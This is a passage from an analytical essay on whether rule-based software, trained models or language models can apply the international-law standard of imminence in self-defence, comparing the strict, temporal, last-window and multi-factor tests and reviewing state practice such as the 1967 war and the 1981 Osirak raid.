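# Can machine-applied rules capture the legal standard of imminence in self-defence?

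## The law of defensive force, and what it would mean to turn it into rules

In international law, self-defence is the right of a state to use force against an armed attack without first getting permission from the United Nations. It is an exception to a general ban on force. If the attack has not yet begun, a widely held but contested view allows the state to strike first, provided the attack is imminent. How close the attack must be is a matter of judgment, and so is whether the force is necessary and proportionate, which the law also requires. Militaries already use software to sort intelligence and recommend targets. Similar software could in principle assess whether the legal conditions for force are met and display the result to a minister or a ship's captain. Whether it could do so correctly depends on what kind of conditions these are.

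### The ban on force and its exception

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, bans members from "the threat or use of force" against other states. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means that one state may help defend another. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that exercises it must immediately report its actions to the Council.

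Anyone can check the Council's records to see whether a state has reported, but most of the other terms need interpreting. For example, the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, counts a use of force as an armed attack only if it is serious in its scale and effects. The United States disagrees and holds that any unlawful use of force qualifies.

The word "occurs" is even harder to interpret. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, distinguishes uses of force by their timing. While an attack is under way, nobody disputes the right to fight it off. Once it has ended, the victim may still use force to prevent the next one if the attack was part of a continuing campaign. If no further attack is in prospect, a late response looks like a reprisal, which most lawyers consider unlawful. Several scholars accept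 anticipatory self-defence against an attack that is imminent but has not begun. According to Roscini, preventive force against a danger that may mature later has no basis in Article 51 or in the general practice of states.

The conditions of necessity and proportionality come from customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The text of Article 51 doesn't mention them. Force is necessary when no reasonable alternative would deal with the attack, such as negotiation, sanctions, police action or, against a cyber attack, defensive measures on the victim's own networks. The state need not try these alternatives first if it can reasonably expect them to fail. Proportionality limits the scale, duration, place and targets of the response, and most scholars measure it against the aim of ending the attack. Both conditions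 apply for as long as the fighting lasts, so a response that was proportionate at first can later become disproportionate.

Lawyers disagree about where imminence belongs among these conditions. Some treat it as a separate requirement and some as a component of necessity, while Roscini prefers to see it as an indicator of necessity, because the nearer the attack, the less likely that anything short of force will stop it. The classic formula, from an 1841 American diplomatic letter about the steamboat *Caroline*, combines imminence and necessity without separating them. A programmer would have to pick one of these views before writing any code. If imminence is a separate requirement, the program needs two tests, and the situation must pass both. If it is only evidence of necessity, the program needs one test, with time to the attack as one input among several.

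All of this belongs to the law on resorting to force, or *jus ad bellum*. The law of armed conflict, *jus in bello*, governs how forces fight once a conflict has begun, and it binds aggressor and defender alike. Both bodies of law have a requirement called proportionality, but they apply it differently. In the law of armed conflict, a commander weighs the civilian harm expected from a particular attack against its concrete military advantage. In self-defence, a state weighs its whole response against the aim of stopping the aggressor, and must count harm to enemy soldiers, third states and the environment as well as to civilians. Heavy bombing of an isolated barracks might kill no civilians, and so satisfy the law of armed conflict, yet go far beyond what defence requires. Software that estimates civilian casualties can therefore help assess whether a single strike is lawful, but it doesn't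 settle whether the state had the right to use force.

### Governments and commanders

Governments and military commanders both make decisions about defensive force. A government considering war usually has days or months to gather intelligence, consult its lawyers, negotiate, and put its case to the Security Council. The commander of a ship or patrol who sees something approaching has seconds or minutes, and acts under rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and how its units may use force. American rules of engagement let a unit fire once it identifies hostile intent, which they define as the threat of imminent use of force. Governments and commanders therefore both have to judge whether a threat is "imminent", but they have very different means of finding out.

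A commander's mistake can also start a war between states. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American depth charges were exploding near a Soviet submarine, and its commander wanted to launch a nuclear-armed torpedo. Another officer on board refused to authorise the launch. The explosions had not convinced him that war had broken out, and he was right. Roscini, who retells the episode, wonders whether an AI system would have recommended the same restraint. The answer would depend largely on the system's rules. A rule that treated nearby explosions as an attack would have favoured firing, while one that required a state of war would have depended on a fact the crew could not establish.

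### Rules and standards

A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, fixes in advance which facts decide a case, while a standard, such as an instruction to drive reasonably, leaves that to judgment in each case. A roadside camera can enforce the speed limit because it only has to measure speed. Before a camera could enforce reasonable driving, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give to rain, traffic and the state of the tyres. Roscini uses the same comparison, arguing that the law of self-defence, unlike a speed limit, is not binary, because it depends on what is reasonable and what is excessive as well as on measurable thresholds.

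Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court or other adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what they did. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges their conduct later. Montana drivers faced that difficulty when the state replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* recounts that the state supreme court struck the law down because drivers had too little notice of what it required.

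Lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once, while a standard takes work every time someone applies it, so the argument for a rule grows stronger the more often the same situation recurs. That argument is therefore stronger for naval captains' decisions than for governments'. Navies frequently meet unidentified aircraft and can work out beforehand what their captains should do, but governments seldom face an armed attack. Roscini notes that relatively few have occurred since 1945, in circumstances so diverse that one may be no guide to the next.

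Kaplow also argued that the choice between rules and standards is separate from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can have hundreds of conditions and still be a rule, as tax codes show. This matters for machines because they handle long lists of conditions better than people do. Casey and Niblett build on this point in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicting that lawmakers will state a broad goal and machines will translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands. A citizen facing a choice would receive the one command, which they call a micro-directive, that fits the situation. The trade-off between rules and standards would then disappear. Frank Pasquale, by contrast, expects in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that most efforts to rewrite law as code will fail because code removes the ambiguity and flexibility on which legal language depends.

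Which of them is right depends on why laws are vague. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but people can disagree about whether the rule covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric car. General terms have clear cases and disputed ones, which Hart called open texture. In a disputed case, whoever applies the rule has to choose, by asking whether the case resembles the clear ones closely enough in the respects that matter. Hart traced the problem to two handicaps, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". The rule's makers did not foresee the electric car, so they had not decided whether the children's pleasure should give way to peace and quiet.

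Computers help a good deal with ignorance of fact, because they can run through millions of combinations of speed, bearing and radio traffic that no drafter would think to list. They help much less with deciding what the rules should aim for, such as how much risk to airline passengers a navy should accept to protect a destroyer and its crew, or how long a state must keep negotiating while its enemy arms. Casey and Niblett's catalogue presupposes a goal precise enough to translate into rules, and states have not agreed on one for imminence. Their proposal looks most promising where a military has already settled such questions and only has to apply its decision quickly.

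Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, thought that even the clear cases were less certain than Hart supposed. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, retells Fuller's counterexample of a working military truck displayed in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, but we can't tell whether the rule should keep it out without considering the rule's purpose. If Fuller was right, a program that matches words to facts may make mistakes in cases that plainly fit a rule's wording as well as in borderline ones.

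### A rule for a warship

Suppose a captain has orders to fire on any aircraft that closes to within 20 nautical miles and does not answer a radio warning. If *d* is the distance to the aircraft and *D* is the limit, the captain must fire when *d* ≤ *D*, *d* is shrinking, and no reply has come. A modest computer with a radar feed and a radio log could apply this rule.

The rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases outside its purpose. An airliner whose crew is listening on another frequency meets every condition, and so does a friendly transport with a dead radio. The rule is also under-inclusive, because it gives the captain no ground to fire on a pilot who means to attack but answers the warning with a false identity, or who releases a missile from 30 miles away. None of the conditions requires force to be necessary, even though the ship might have been able to turn away or call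 a fighter to identify the aircraft.

Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. An airliner at 480 knots, an ordinary cruising speed, covers eight miles a minute, so a 20-mile line gives the captain two and a half minutes. A 40-mile line doubles that time but quadruples the area of sea over which a silent airliner becomes a target. Extra conditions help only up to a point. An exemption for aircraft on published civil routes would spare most airliners, but an attacker would then know which route to fly. Hart thought the problem was general, because treating a few features as necessary and sufficient secures predictability only by settling future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

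### Written rules, trained models and language models

The warship's order is a hand-written rule, in which a person chose the conditions and the number. Engineers can instead train a model on past examples labelled as threats or as harmless, so that it learns a pattern that separates them. Or they can give the legal materials and the facts to a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text, and ask it for a verdict.

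Hart's comparison of two ways to teach a boy how to behave in church fits the first pair of methods rather well. The father can tell his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering, or he can take off his own hat and tell the boy to watch. The spoken instruction identifies what matters, while the demonstration leaves the boy to work out whether it matters which hand his father used. Children fill the gap with a general sense of what adults care about. A trained threat model has only its examples and whatever its designers built in, so if every attacker in the examples came from the north, it may treat an approach from the north as a sign of attack. The 20-mile rule is flawed too, but a person who reads it can see what is wrong with it.

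Language models have changed the argument about whether legal standards can be built into machines. Roscini doubts that reasonableness can be turned into computer code, relying on a 2019 analysis in which the International Committee of the Red Cross stated that AI systems recognise objects without understanding what concepts mean. His doubt is well founded for hand-written conditions, but it has less force for a system that can apply a phrase such as "reasonably available" without a prior definition.

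Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested something close to this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case file that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A car accident had severely injured a passenger, and the judge had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, or the law of Nebraska, which had no cap. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, where a rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sat in South Dakota, where a standard required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. The judges gave it 52% of the time, and did better with the rule. Some older models were much less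 reliable. GPT-4.1 chose the parties' home state whatever the law required, so it scored 100% on the standard and zero on the rule.

A current language model can, then, apply an open-ended legal test with great consistency. It is less clear how far this applies to defensive force, because the case file included a judge's findings of fact. The model never had to work out what had happened, which is most of the difficulty for a captain watching a radar screen. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard had only one correct answer. Its text lists several connections for a court to consider, including the place of injury, and a judge who chose the accident state may have used the discretion that a standard allows. If so, competent lawyers can differ on the question, and a user who saw only the model's verdict, the same in every run, would not learn that they do. Posner and Saran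 had found a similar formalism in *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier experiment with a war crimes appeal, where GPT followed the precedents regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was.

### Decision aids and weapons

The legal stakes also depend on what people use the machine for. Roscini divides decision aids into descriptive ones, which organise and present data, predictive ones, which estimate the probability of future events, and prescriptive ones, which recommend a course of action. On the warship, a descriptive aid might mark an aircraft as approaching and silent, a predictive one might put the chance of an attack at 30%, and a prescriptive one might advise the captain to send up a fighter. Israel's Gospel system is prescriptive. It searches intelligence data for buildings and equipment that may belong to the enemy and recommends targets to a human analyst. Even a perfectly accurate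 predictive aid can leave the legal question open, because somebody still has to decide whether a 30% chance is enough.

Autonomous weapons differ because they carry out the decision themselves. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats the US Department of Defense's definition as typical. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In 2026, a group of governmental experts under a UN weapons convention agreed on a similar definition of lethal autonomous weapons, adding that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood observe that the American definition includes devices that have existed for decades, such as landmines. Landmines apply a rule with a single condition, and the harm they have done to civilians shows how such a rule can be over-inclusive.

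In practice, an aid can come to function as a weapon. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is more dangerous when there is little time to check. An operator who approves every recommendation has in effect handed the decision to the machine.

### Four tests of capture

Capturing the legal standard of imminence, in a sense strict enough to be useful, means passing four tests. A machine can produce verdicts about imminence without passing them.

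1. The machine gives the right verdict in undisputed cases. Even very loose standards have some: Hart pointed out that a price can be so high that nobody could call it fair. A full-scale invasion in progress is an armed attack. A neighbour's purchase of fighter aircraft, with nothing more, is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one.

2. In disputed cases the machine gives a verdict that a competent lawyer could defend, and it reports the disagreement. Some lawyers hold that an attack is imminent once the defender faces its last effective chance to stop it, however far off the attack may be. Others insist that the attack be close in time. A bare answer of "imminent" can conceal a choice between these views, and the choice belongs to the government that has to answer for it.

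3. The machine relies only on facts that the defender could have known at the time. A state, as Roscini puts the duty, must assess necessity and proportionality on the information reasonably available when it responds. Trained models can fail here without anyone noticing. If the labels in the training data record how each encounter ended, the model learns to predict outcomes, and outcomes are a poor guide to lawfulness. A captain may reasonably fire on an aircraft that turns out to be harmless, and another may hit a real attacker on no evidence at all.

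4. The machine gives reasons that a person can check and contest. Roscini argues that a system which merely reports a 90% likelihood of attack has not done enough, and that it must at least indicate its grounds. The state will need them for its report to the Security Council and perhaps before a court. A captain with two and a half minutes can hardly study them, so for a ship most of the checking has to happen earlier, when officers approve the system, and later, when an inquiry goes through the log.

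The three ways of building the machine perform unevenly on these tests. The 20-mile rule uses only facts on the captain's own instruments, and anyone can see how it reached its answer, but it gets one of the clearest cases wrong by classing a silent airliner as a threat. A trained model may distinguish airliners from attackers far better but provide no explanation of how it does so. A language model can set out both sides of a legal dispute in good prose, but it is harder to establish whether the prose reflects what produced the verdict. Posner and Saran remark that judges, too, do not always give their real reasons.

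## Imminence: the competing legal tests, written as rules

Most arguments about imminence go back to a small raid across the Niagara River in 1837. A rebellion against British rule in Upper Canada had just failed, and its leader, William Lyon Mackenzie, was holding out with his followers on Navy Island. The American steamboat *Caroline* brought them supplies and volunteers. On the night of 29 December, about eighty men on the British side crossed to the American shore, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. An American, Amos Durfee, died. The United States protested, and Britain replied that it had acted in self-defence.

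Part of the British case concerned what the *Caroline* was about to do. Forcese's *Impasse* describes an affidavit from an American whom the raiders had captured. He swore that the boat belonged to the rebels, and that he had heard the watch tell the crew to sleep well because they would be ferrying more men the next day. The affidavit was useful evidence that the boat would carry more men, but much weaker evidence that those men would then attack Canada.

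In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, wrote to the British envoy that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the formula, and the Nuremberg Tribunal later used the same words in judging Germany's invasion of Norway.

Each phrase requires a decision-maker to establish something. "Instant" concerns time, but Webster gave no figure. "Overwhelming" presumably concerns the gravity of the danger, so the decision-maker must estimate the damage. For "no choice of means", the decision-maker must list the alternatives to force and judge that none would work. For "no moment for deliberation", the state must compare the time left with the time a responsible decision takes. Read literally, that phrase would rule out any government that had consulted its lawyers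 first. Software would make it even harder to satisfy, because staff who can analyse a threat faster can deliberate more in the time available.

All four phrases describe the necessity, not the attack. A state might have an instant need to act against an attack that is months away, if tonight is its only chance to prevent it. Webster probably had no such case in mind, but his wording covers it, and lawyers now disagree about whether the law allows a state to act in that situation.

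### The strict test: no force before the attack begins

On the narrowest view there is no anticipatory right at all:

> Force is lawful only if an armed attack has begun.

The view rests on the word "occurs" in Article 51. Robertson, in *Self-Defense against Computer Network Attack under International Law*, lists Hans Kelsen, Louis Henkin and Ian Brownlie among its supporters, and Naderi (2026) still defends it. It also has government support. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law*, a 2025 post on the blog Opinio Juris, quotes a 2019 declaration by ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, that Article 51 is restrictive and "should not be re-written or re-interpreted".

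One argument for the strict test is that a rule is harder to abuse than a standard. Albrecht Randelzhofer, whose commentary on the Charter is discussed by Robertson, thought that imminence usually could not be established by objective criteria, so the decision would fall to the threatened state, which could abuse it. He preferred a rule that outsiders could check, even though it would sometimes forbid a justified defence. The British jurist Humphrey Waldock had objected to such a reading in 1952, complaining that it would "protect the aggressor's right to the first stroke".

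The word "begun" makes this test hard to program, although the test has only one condition and that condition is an event. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, accepted the strict reading but argued that an attack can begin before anyone fires. If troops cross a lightly guarded frontier and take up positions before the victim notices, he argued, the victim may fire first without being the attacker. He went further, arguing that if American pilots had shot down the Japanese aircraft over the high seas on their way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, Japan would still have been responsible for an armed attack. His modern example was a missile site whose radar has locked on to a target. He called force in such cases interceptive self-defence, and thought the decisive question was "whether the die has been cast".

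A program can detect a border crossing, a flight path or a radar lock, but not whether a decision is irreversible. The Japanese pilots could have turned back on a radio order, and a radar crew may lock on only to warn. Dinstein, as quoted by Robertson, allowed for this by requiring commitment "in an ostensibly irrevocable way". The word "ostensibly" makes the test depend on appearances, and somebody has to decide which appearances are enough.

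When "begun" is read this broadly, the strict test comes close to its rivals. Wilmshurst's *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (2005) sets out the law following consultations with British lawyers and scholars at the think tank Chatham House. It warns against overstating the difference between the tests, because many lawyers who reject anticipatory self-defence treat an attack as under way when active preparations are well advanced and the attacker has both the intent and the capability.

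The strict test still requires prediction, because a victim that responds after an attack must expect another. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, adds that by then the attacker has at least shown its willingness to use force. Casey Biggerstaff, in *Operation Rising Lion and the Self-Defense Condition of Immediacy* (2025), distinguishes imminence, which prevents a state from responding too early, from immediacy, which prevents it from responding too late. Where two states attack each other every few months, lawyers can disagree about which limit applies, because the same strike may be a late response to the last attack or an early response to the next. Even a program that applies the strict test would therefore need a rule for when an attack has ended.

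### The temporal test: too close for any alternative

The temporal test allows a state to strike first, but only at the last stage before the blow:

> Force is lawful only if (i) an attack is coming, (ii) it will come soon, and (iii) the defender could not use the time left to try an alternative with a reasonable chance of success.

Let *a* be the time until the attack, and *r* the time the quickest workable alternative would take. Condition (iii) holds when *a* < *r*. If an attack is two days away and the Security Council could stop it within one day, the state has to go to the Council.

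This test is probably the most widely accepted of those that allow any anticipation. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said in 2005 that Article 51 covers an imminent attack as well as one that has happened. In *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a professor of military law based in the Netherlands, finds broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack in the "reasonably proximate future". Davit Khachatryan, in *Israel's Rising Lion* (2025), describes a version that requires preparations to have reached an advanced and observable stage.

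Observers can see many of the inputs. Robertson lists mobilisation, the movement of troops, ships and aircraft, and exercises that look like rehearsals. The variable *a* is harder to determine. For a missile in flight, it can be calculated from speed and distance, but for an army massed on a border, analysts can work out only the earliest moment at which it could attack. If the program sets *a* to that moment, an army that could cross within a day is always within a day of attacking, so the program may permit force for as long as the army stays, even if it is only exercising. Setting *a* to the actual time of attack requires knowing the enemy's plans. The problem is most extreme for cyber attacks, because an attacker who needs only a few keystrokes could strike within seconds at any time.

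Condition (ii) has no numerical threshold either. Gill thinks the time requirement is essential but does not take it literally, and "reasonably proximate" could mean hours for an air raid and weeks for an invasion. A programmer could drop the condition and rely on the comparison of *a* with *r*. But then the closeness of the attack would matter only as a measure of whether alternatives remain, which would make the test more like the next one.

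### The last-window test

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed in 2003 that the state's remaining opportunities should decide the matter. He applied the test in *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), on Articles of War, the blog of a law institute at the US Military Academy at West Point:

> Force is lawful only if (i) the attacker can carry out the attack, (ii) the attacker has irrevocably committed to it, and (iii) the defender must act now or lose the ability to defend itself effectively.

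If any condition fails, the force is preventive and unlawful. The rule does not include the time until the attack. In *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (2025), Nicholas Tsagourias, a professor at the University of Sheffield, names the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia as governments that have adopted a wider reading of this kind. Heller would probably add Israel, which told the Security Council in 2025 that it had acted in "the last window of opportunity".

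The argument for the test starts from the purpose of the time requirement, which Schmitt says was to give diplomacy as long as possible to work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government argued that its enemies could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning. The last chance to stop such an attack may come before any preparations are visible, and a state that keeps negotiating past that point may be unable to defend itself when the talks fail. Eric Holder, the US Attorney General, made the same point in 2012 when he denied that a president must wait until the time, place and manner of an attack are clear. Schmitt thinks it absurd for the law to make a state absorb a first blow it could have prevented. Tsagourias finds the argument strongest for nuclear weapons, because a state may be unable to defend itself after a nuclear strike, so a right it can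 exercise only then is of little use.

Satellites and inspectors can establish much about capability, but they can't observe commitment, which is a state of mind. In Iran's case, Schmitt infers commitment from decades of statements by its leaders calling for Israel's destruction, and from apparent progress towards the means to carry it out. If there is doubt about whether they mean it, he would have the side making the threats bear the risk of error. He also records the opposing view that such speeches serve domestic politics and prove no intention to use a nuclear weapon. A language model could classify the speeches as threatening, and both sides would agree, but they would still disagree about whether the speeches show commitment.

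Condition (iii) concerns future opportunities, so it depends on the defender as well as the attacker. A state with bombs that reach deep bunkers can wait longer than a state without them. Schmitt accepted in 2003 that weak states may lawfully act sooner than strong ones against an identical threat. The program would need an accurate inventory of its own side's weapons, and two allies with the same intelligence about the enemy could get different answers.

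### The dispute over the last window

Legal scholars closely scrutinised the last-window test in June 2025, after Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. Tsagourias judged Israel's action lawful. Schmitt thought lawyers could make a legally arguable case on either side. Heller replied that the test isn't the law and shouldn't become it.

Heller's argument about the present law rests largely on how few states support the claimed right. A new customary rule needs the general support of states, but at most four have claimed this right, and the Non-Aligned Movement has repeatedly opposed any widening of Article 51. Tsagourias argued that the positions of the three governments deserve weight even if other states have not stated theirs. Heller answers that the other states have stated their positions, and that a handful of states cannot change the law for some 190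 others that have not acquiesced.

The count of governments is hard to rebut, but it supports a broader conclusion than Heller needs. The passages he quotes from the Movement's declaration oppose pre-emptive attack in general and do not mention a last window, so they also count against the temporal test. Heller regards that test as the most that customary law could allow, and he admits that its status is debatable. A programmer who simply followed the larger number of governments would have to write the strict test.

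In a second post, *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025), Schmitt conceded that the last-window test reinterprets the law. He defends such "interpretive adaptation" when circumstances have changed in ways nobody foresaw when the rule took shape, provided the state acts in good faith, respects the rule's purpose and avoids manifestly unreasonable results. He adds that anticipatory self-defence has a similar history. The legal scholar Thomas Franck found that the Charter's negotiators had deliberately excluded it, yet most participants in the 2025 debate took some version of it for granted. Heller would leave any further change to all states, not only the Western ones that often use force.

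Heller's other argument is that the test should not become law because it is easy to stretch. In 2022 Schmitt rejected Russia's claim to be defending itself against Ukraine, and listed the capability to mount an armed attack as an essential element of the test. In 2025, when nobody was claiming that Iran had a nuclear weapon, Schmitt extended this element to cover capability likely to be acquired in the near term, on the grounds that Iran could assemble a weapon quickly and store it underground, out of reach. Heller asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, how well protected the weapons programme must be, and how likely it must be to succeed. He raises these questions as legal objections, but a programmer would also have to answer them with specific values before code could apply the test.

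Schmitt offers an explanation for the missing values. States could agree that a territorial sea extends at most twelve nautical miles because constant disputes over fishing and navigation made them want a clear limit. On the use of force, their interests differ so much that they settle for vague wording, which each can read in its own way. He would let a state act on less certainty when the possible harm is catastrophic, and would judge it by what a reasonable state would have done. His account explains the vagueness rather well, but a government that wanted to program the test would still have to choose the values itself.

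Both sides accept that the last-window test is not the only vague one. Heller concedes that temporal imminence is already difficult to judge, and that the strict reading may be too narrow in an age of hypersonic missiles. But he fears that removing the time requirement altogether will lead to more honest mistakes about other states' intentions and, more often, to convenient pretexts. Gill thinks this would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war.

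Wilmshurst also objects that nobody can judge afterwards whether force against a threat that had not yet materialised was lawful. Schmitt's test is meant to exclude such force, but if capability includes weapons not yet built, the objection applies to the test too. The objection is especially strong for trained models, because a successful strike on a weapons programme prevents anyone from learning whether the attack would have come, so nobody could reliably label the case as a real threat or a false one.

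Heller has the stronger argument about the current law. For a programmer, though, the most telling evidence may be that Schmitt, the test's leading advocate, applied it to a case he had studied closely and found two defensible answers. A program that printed only one of them would be adding a judgment that Schmitt declined to make.

### The multi-factor test: a list without weights

Daniel Bethlehem, who took part in the Chatham House study and later became legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles in 2012 on self-defence against armed groups. His Principle 8, which Tsagourias quotes and applies to a conflict between states, makes imminence depend on all the relevant circumstances, including:

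- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack belongs to a pattern of continuing armed activity
- the scale of the attack, and the harm it would probably do if nobody acted
- the likelihood of a later opportunity for effective defence that would do less collateral harm.

The state need not know where the attack will fall or its exact form, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack is imminent. Closeness in time is now one of five factors, and the last window of opportunity is another. Tsagourias attributes this contextual approach to the same three governments and says it can justify the last window. Wilmshurst gives a slightly different list, adding the defender's geographical situation and the risks of a mistaken assessment.

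Analysts can document the pattern of past attacks and estimate the scale of a future one from the weapons available. They have to infer how probable that attack is and whether there will be later opportunities for defence. Even with perfect information, the test would be incomplete, because the principles give the factors no weights and set no total that a case must reach.

Suppose a programmer scores two of the factors, probability and scale, from 0 to 1, and permits force when their weighted average reaches 0.6. A border raid is very likely (0.9) but small (0.2), while a nuclear strike is unlikely (0.2) but of the greatest possible scale (1.0). If probability counts double, the raid scores (2 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.67 and the nuclear strike 0.47, so the state may act only against the raid. If scale counts double, the raid scores 0.43 and the nuclear strike 0.73, so the state may act only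 against the nuclear strike. But when scale counts double, even a nuclear strike with no chance of happening scores 0.67 and passes. The programmer could prevent this by requiring a minimum probability as a separate condition, or by multiplying the factors, but Bethlehem's principles require neither.

Human lawyers can apply the list without this problem when they find that every factor points the same way. An article in *Justice*, a journal for Jewish lawyers, defends Israel's strikes in this way, working through numbered considerations. Its case is that a nuclear attack would have been catastrophic and that no later opportunity would have caused less collateral damage. Gill, considering the same events, found no open sign of concrete preparations for a nuclear attack and thought that alternatives remained. Deciding which view is right requires knowing how far the scale of a catastrophe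 can make up for missing preparations, which the list does not specify.

### A missile and a weapons programme

The four tests agree more often than the dispute suggests. Suppose a radar detects a ballistic missile that will hit a city in 720 seconds. The crew needs 30 seconds to fire an interceptor, which needs another 150 to reach the missile, and the collision must happen at least 60 seconds before impact to keep debris off the city. The latest moment for a decision is therefore

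720 − 60 − 150 − 30 = 480 seconds after detection.

If the commander wants to allow another 170 seconds for a second shot in case the first misses, the deadline moves forward to 310 seconds.

Under the strict test, force is lawful because the attack has begun. Even Randelzhofer, who allowed self-defence only after the launch of an attack, would have allowed it here. The temporal test gives the same result, since twelve minutes is too short for diplomacy to work. Under the last-window test, the launch proves both capability and commitment, and the deadline can be calculated by subtraction. Nearly every factor on Bethlehem's list is high, so any sensible weights would also make force lawful. The remaining doubts are about the facts, such as whether the radar track is a missile.

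The code has to check for an attack in progress before it reaches the last-window conditions, because once an attack has begun, the defender no longer has to show that it is imminent. Condition (iii) of the last-window test requires that the defender must act now or lose its chance. At 100 seconds the defender could still wait more than six minutes, so a program that applied the condition literally would make it wait until the deadline, even though the attack has already begun.

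Suppose instead that a hostile state may build a nuclear weapon within a year. The strict test rules out force because no attack has begun. So does the temporal test, because a year leaves room for negotiation, inspections and sanctions. These verdicts are as easy to compute as those for the missile, but a supporter of the last-window test would say that they may be fatally wrong.

The last-window test gives no such clear answer. On Schmitt's 2022 wording, the state lacks the capability, and the analysis ends there. On his 2025 wording, the result depends first on whether a year is "near-term". If it is, the program must establish that the state is committed to using a weapon it does not yet have, and then calculate the deadline. By analogy with the missile, the deadline would be the last date on which a strike could succeed, less the time needed to prepare it. That date could be next month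 if the state moves its equipment into a mountain, or eighteen months away if its engineers run into trouble. It becomes later if the defender acquires a better bomb, and there is no deadline at all if the government changes its mind. Unlike the missile's path, which was fixed at launch, this deadline depends on decisions that the two governments may not have made yet. In an April 2025 interview that Tsagourias quotes, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put Iran "months, not years" from a weapon and said in the same answer that "dates are always arbitrary".

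The result under Bethlehem's list depends on how its factors are weighted. The possible harm is immense, but the attack is neither close nor clearly probable.

Software could run all four tests side by side and show a minister where their results differ, but someone would still have to define "begun", "soon" and "near-term" and choose the weights. A system that has to return one answer needs one test, chosen before the programmer starts work. Intelligence about the weapons programme would not settle which test to use, because that is a question of law on which governments disagree.

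## State practice: what governments have called imminent, and whether a rule can be drawn from it

When governments disagree about the law, lawyers look at what states have done and how other states reacted. An engineer would look there for training data. A usable example needs a record of what the defender knew before it struck, the legal reason it gave, and a verdict to serve as the label. Courts have ruled on hardly any of the best-known cases, so the verdict usually has to come from other governments' reactions.

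### Israel in 1967 and the Iraqi reactor in 1981

In May 1967 Egypt made UN peacekeepers leave the Sinai peninsula, moved large forces towards Israel and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Lawyers often cite the attack as the leading example of anticipatory self-defence, although Israel at first told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had already moved against it. The Council called for a ceasefire without condemning Israel, and did not adopt a Soviet draft resolution that would have done so.

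How someone labels this case depends partly on when they label it. Everyone could see the Egyptian troops, but a government may mass troops to invade, to deter an attack or to extract concessions. Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet in June 1967, said as prime minister in 1982 that the Egyptian deployment had not proved an attack was coming, and that Israel had decided to attack. The failure of the Soviet draft is also ambiguous, because some governments may have thought Israel's action lawful while others were taking sides in the Cold War.

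The verdict on Osirak is much firmer. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed this reactor near Baghdad, which Israel said Iraq was about to start up. Israel argued that Iraq meant to use it to make nuclear bombs, and that bombing it once it was running would scatter radioactive material over the city. This was a last-window argument, two decades before Schmitt formulated the test. In Resolution 487 the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes the American position in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). The United States saw no evidence that Iraq "had launched or was planning to launch an attack", and did not accept that the capacity to destroy another state was enough to justify force.

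A further argument for the raid was that Israel and Iraq were still at war. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and never signed an armistice, and Dinstein later defended the raid as part of that war. On this view Israel did not need to show that an attack was imminent, but the Council still condemned the raid.

### The doctrine of 2002 and the killing of Soleimani

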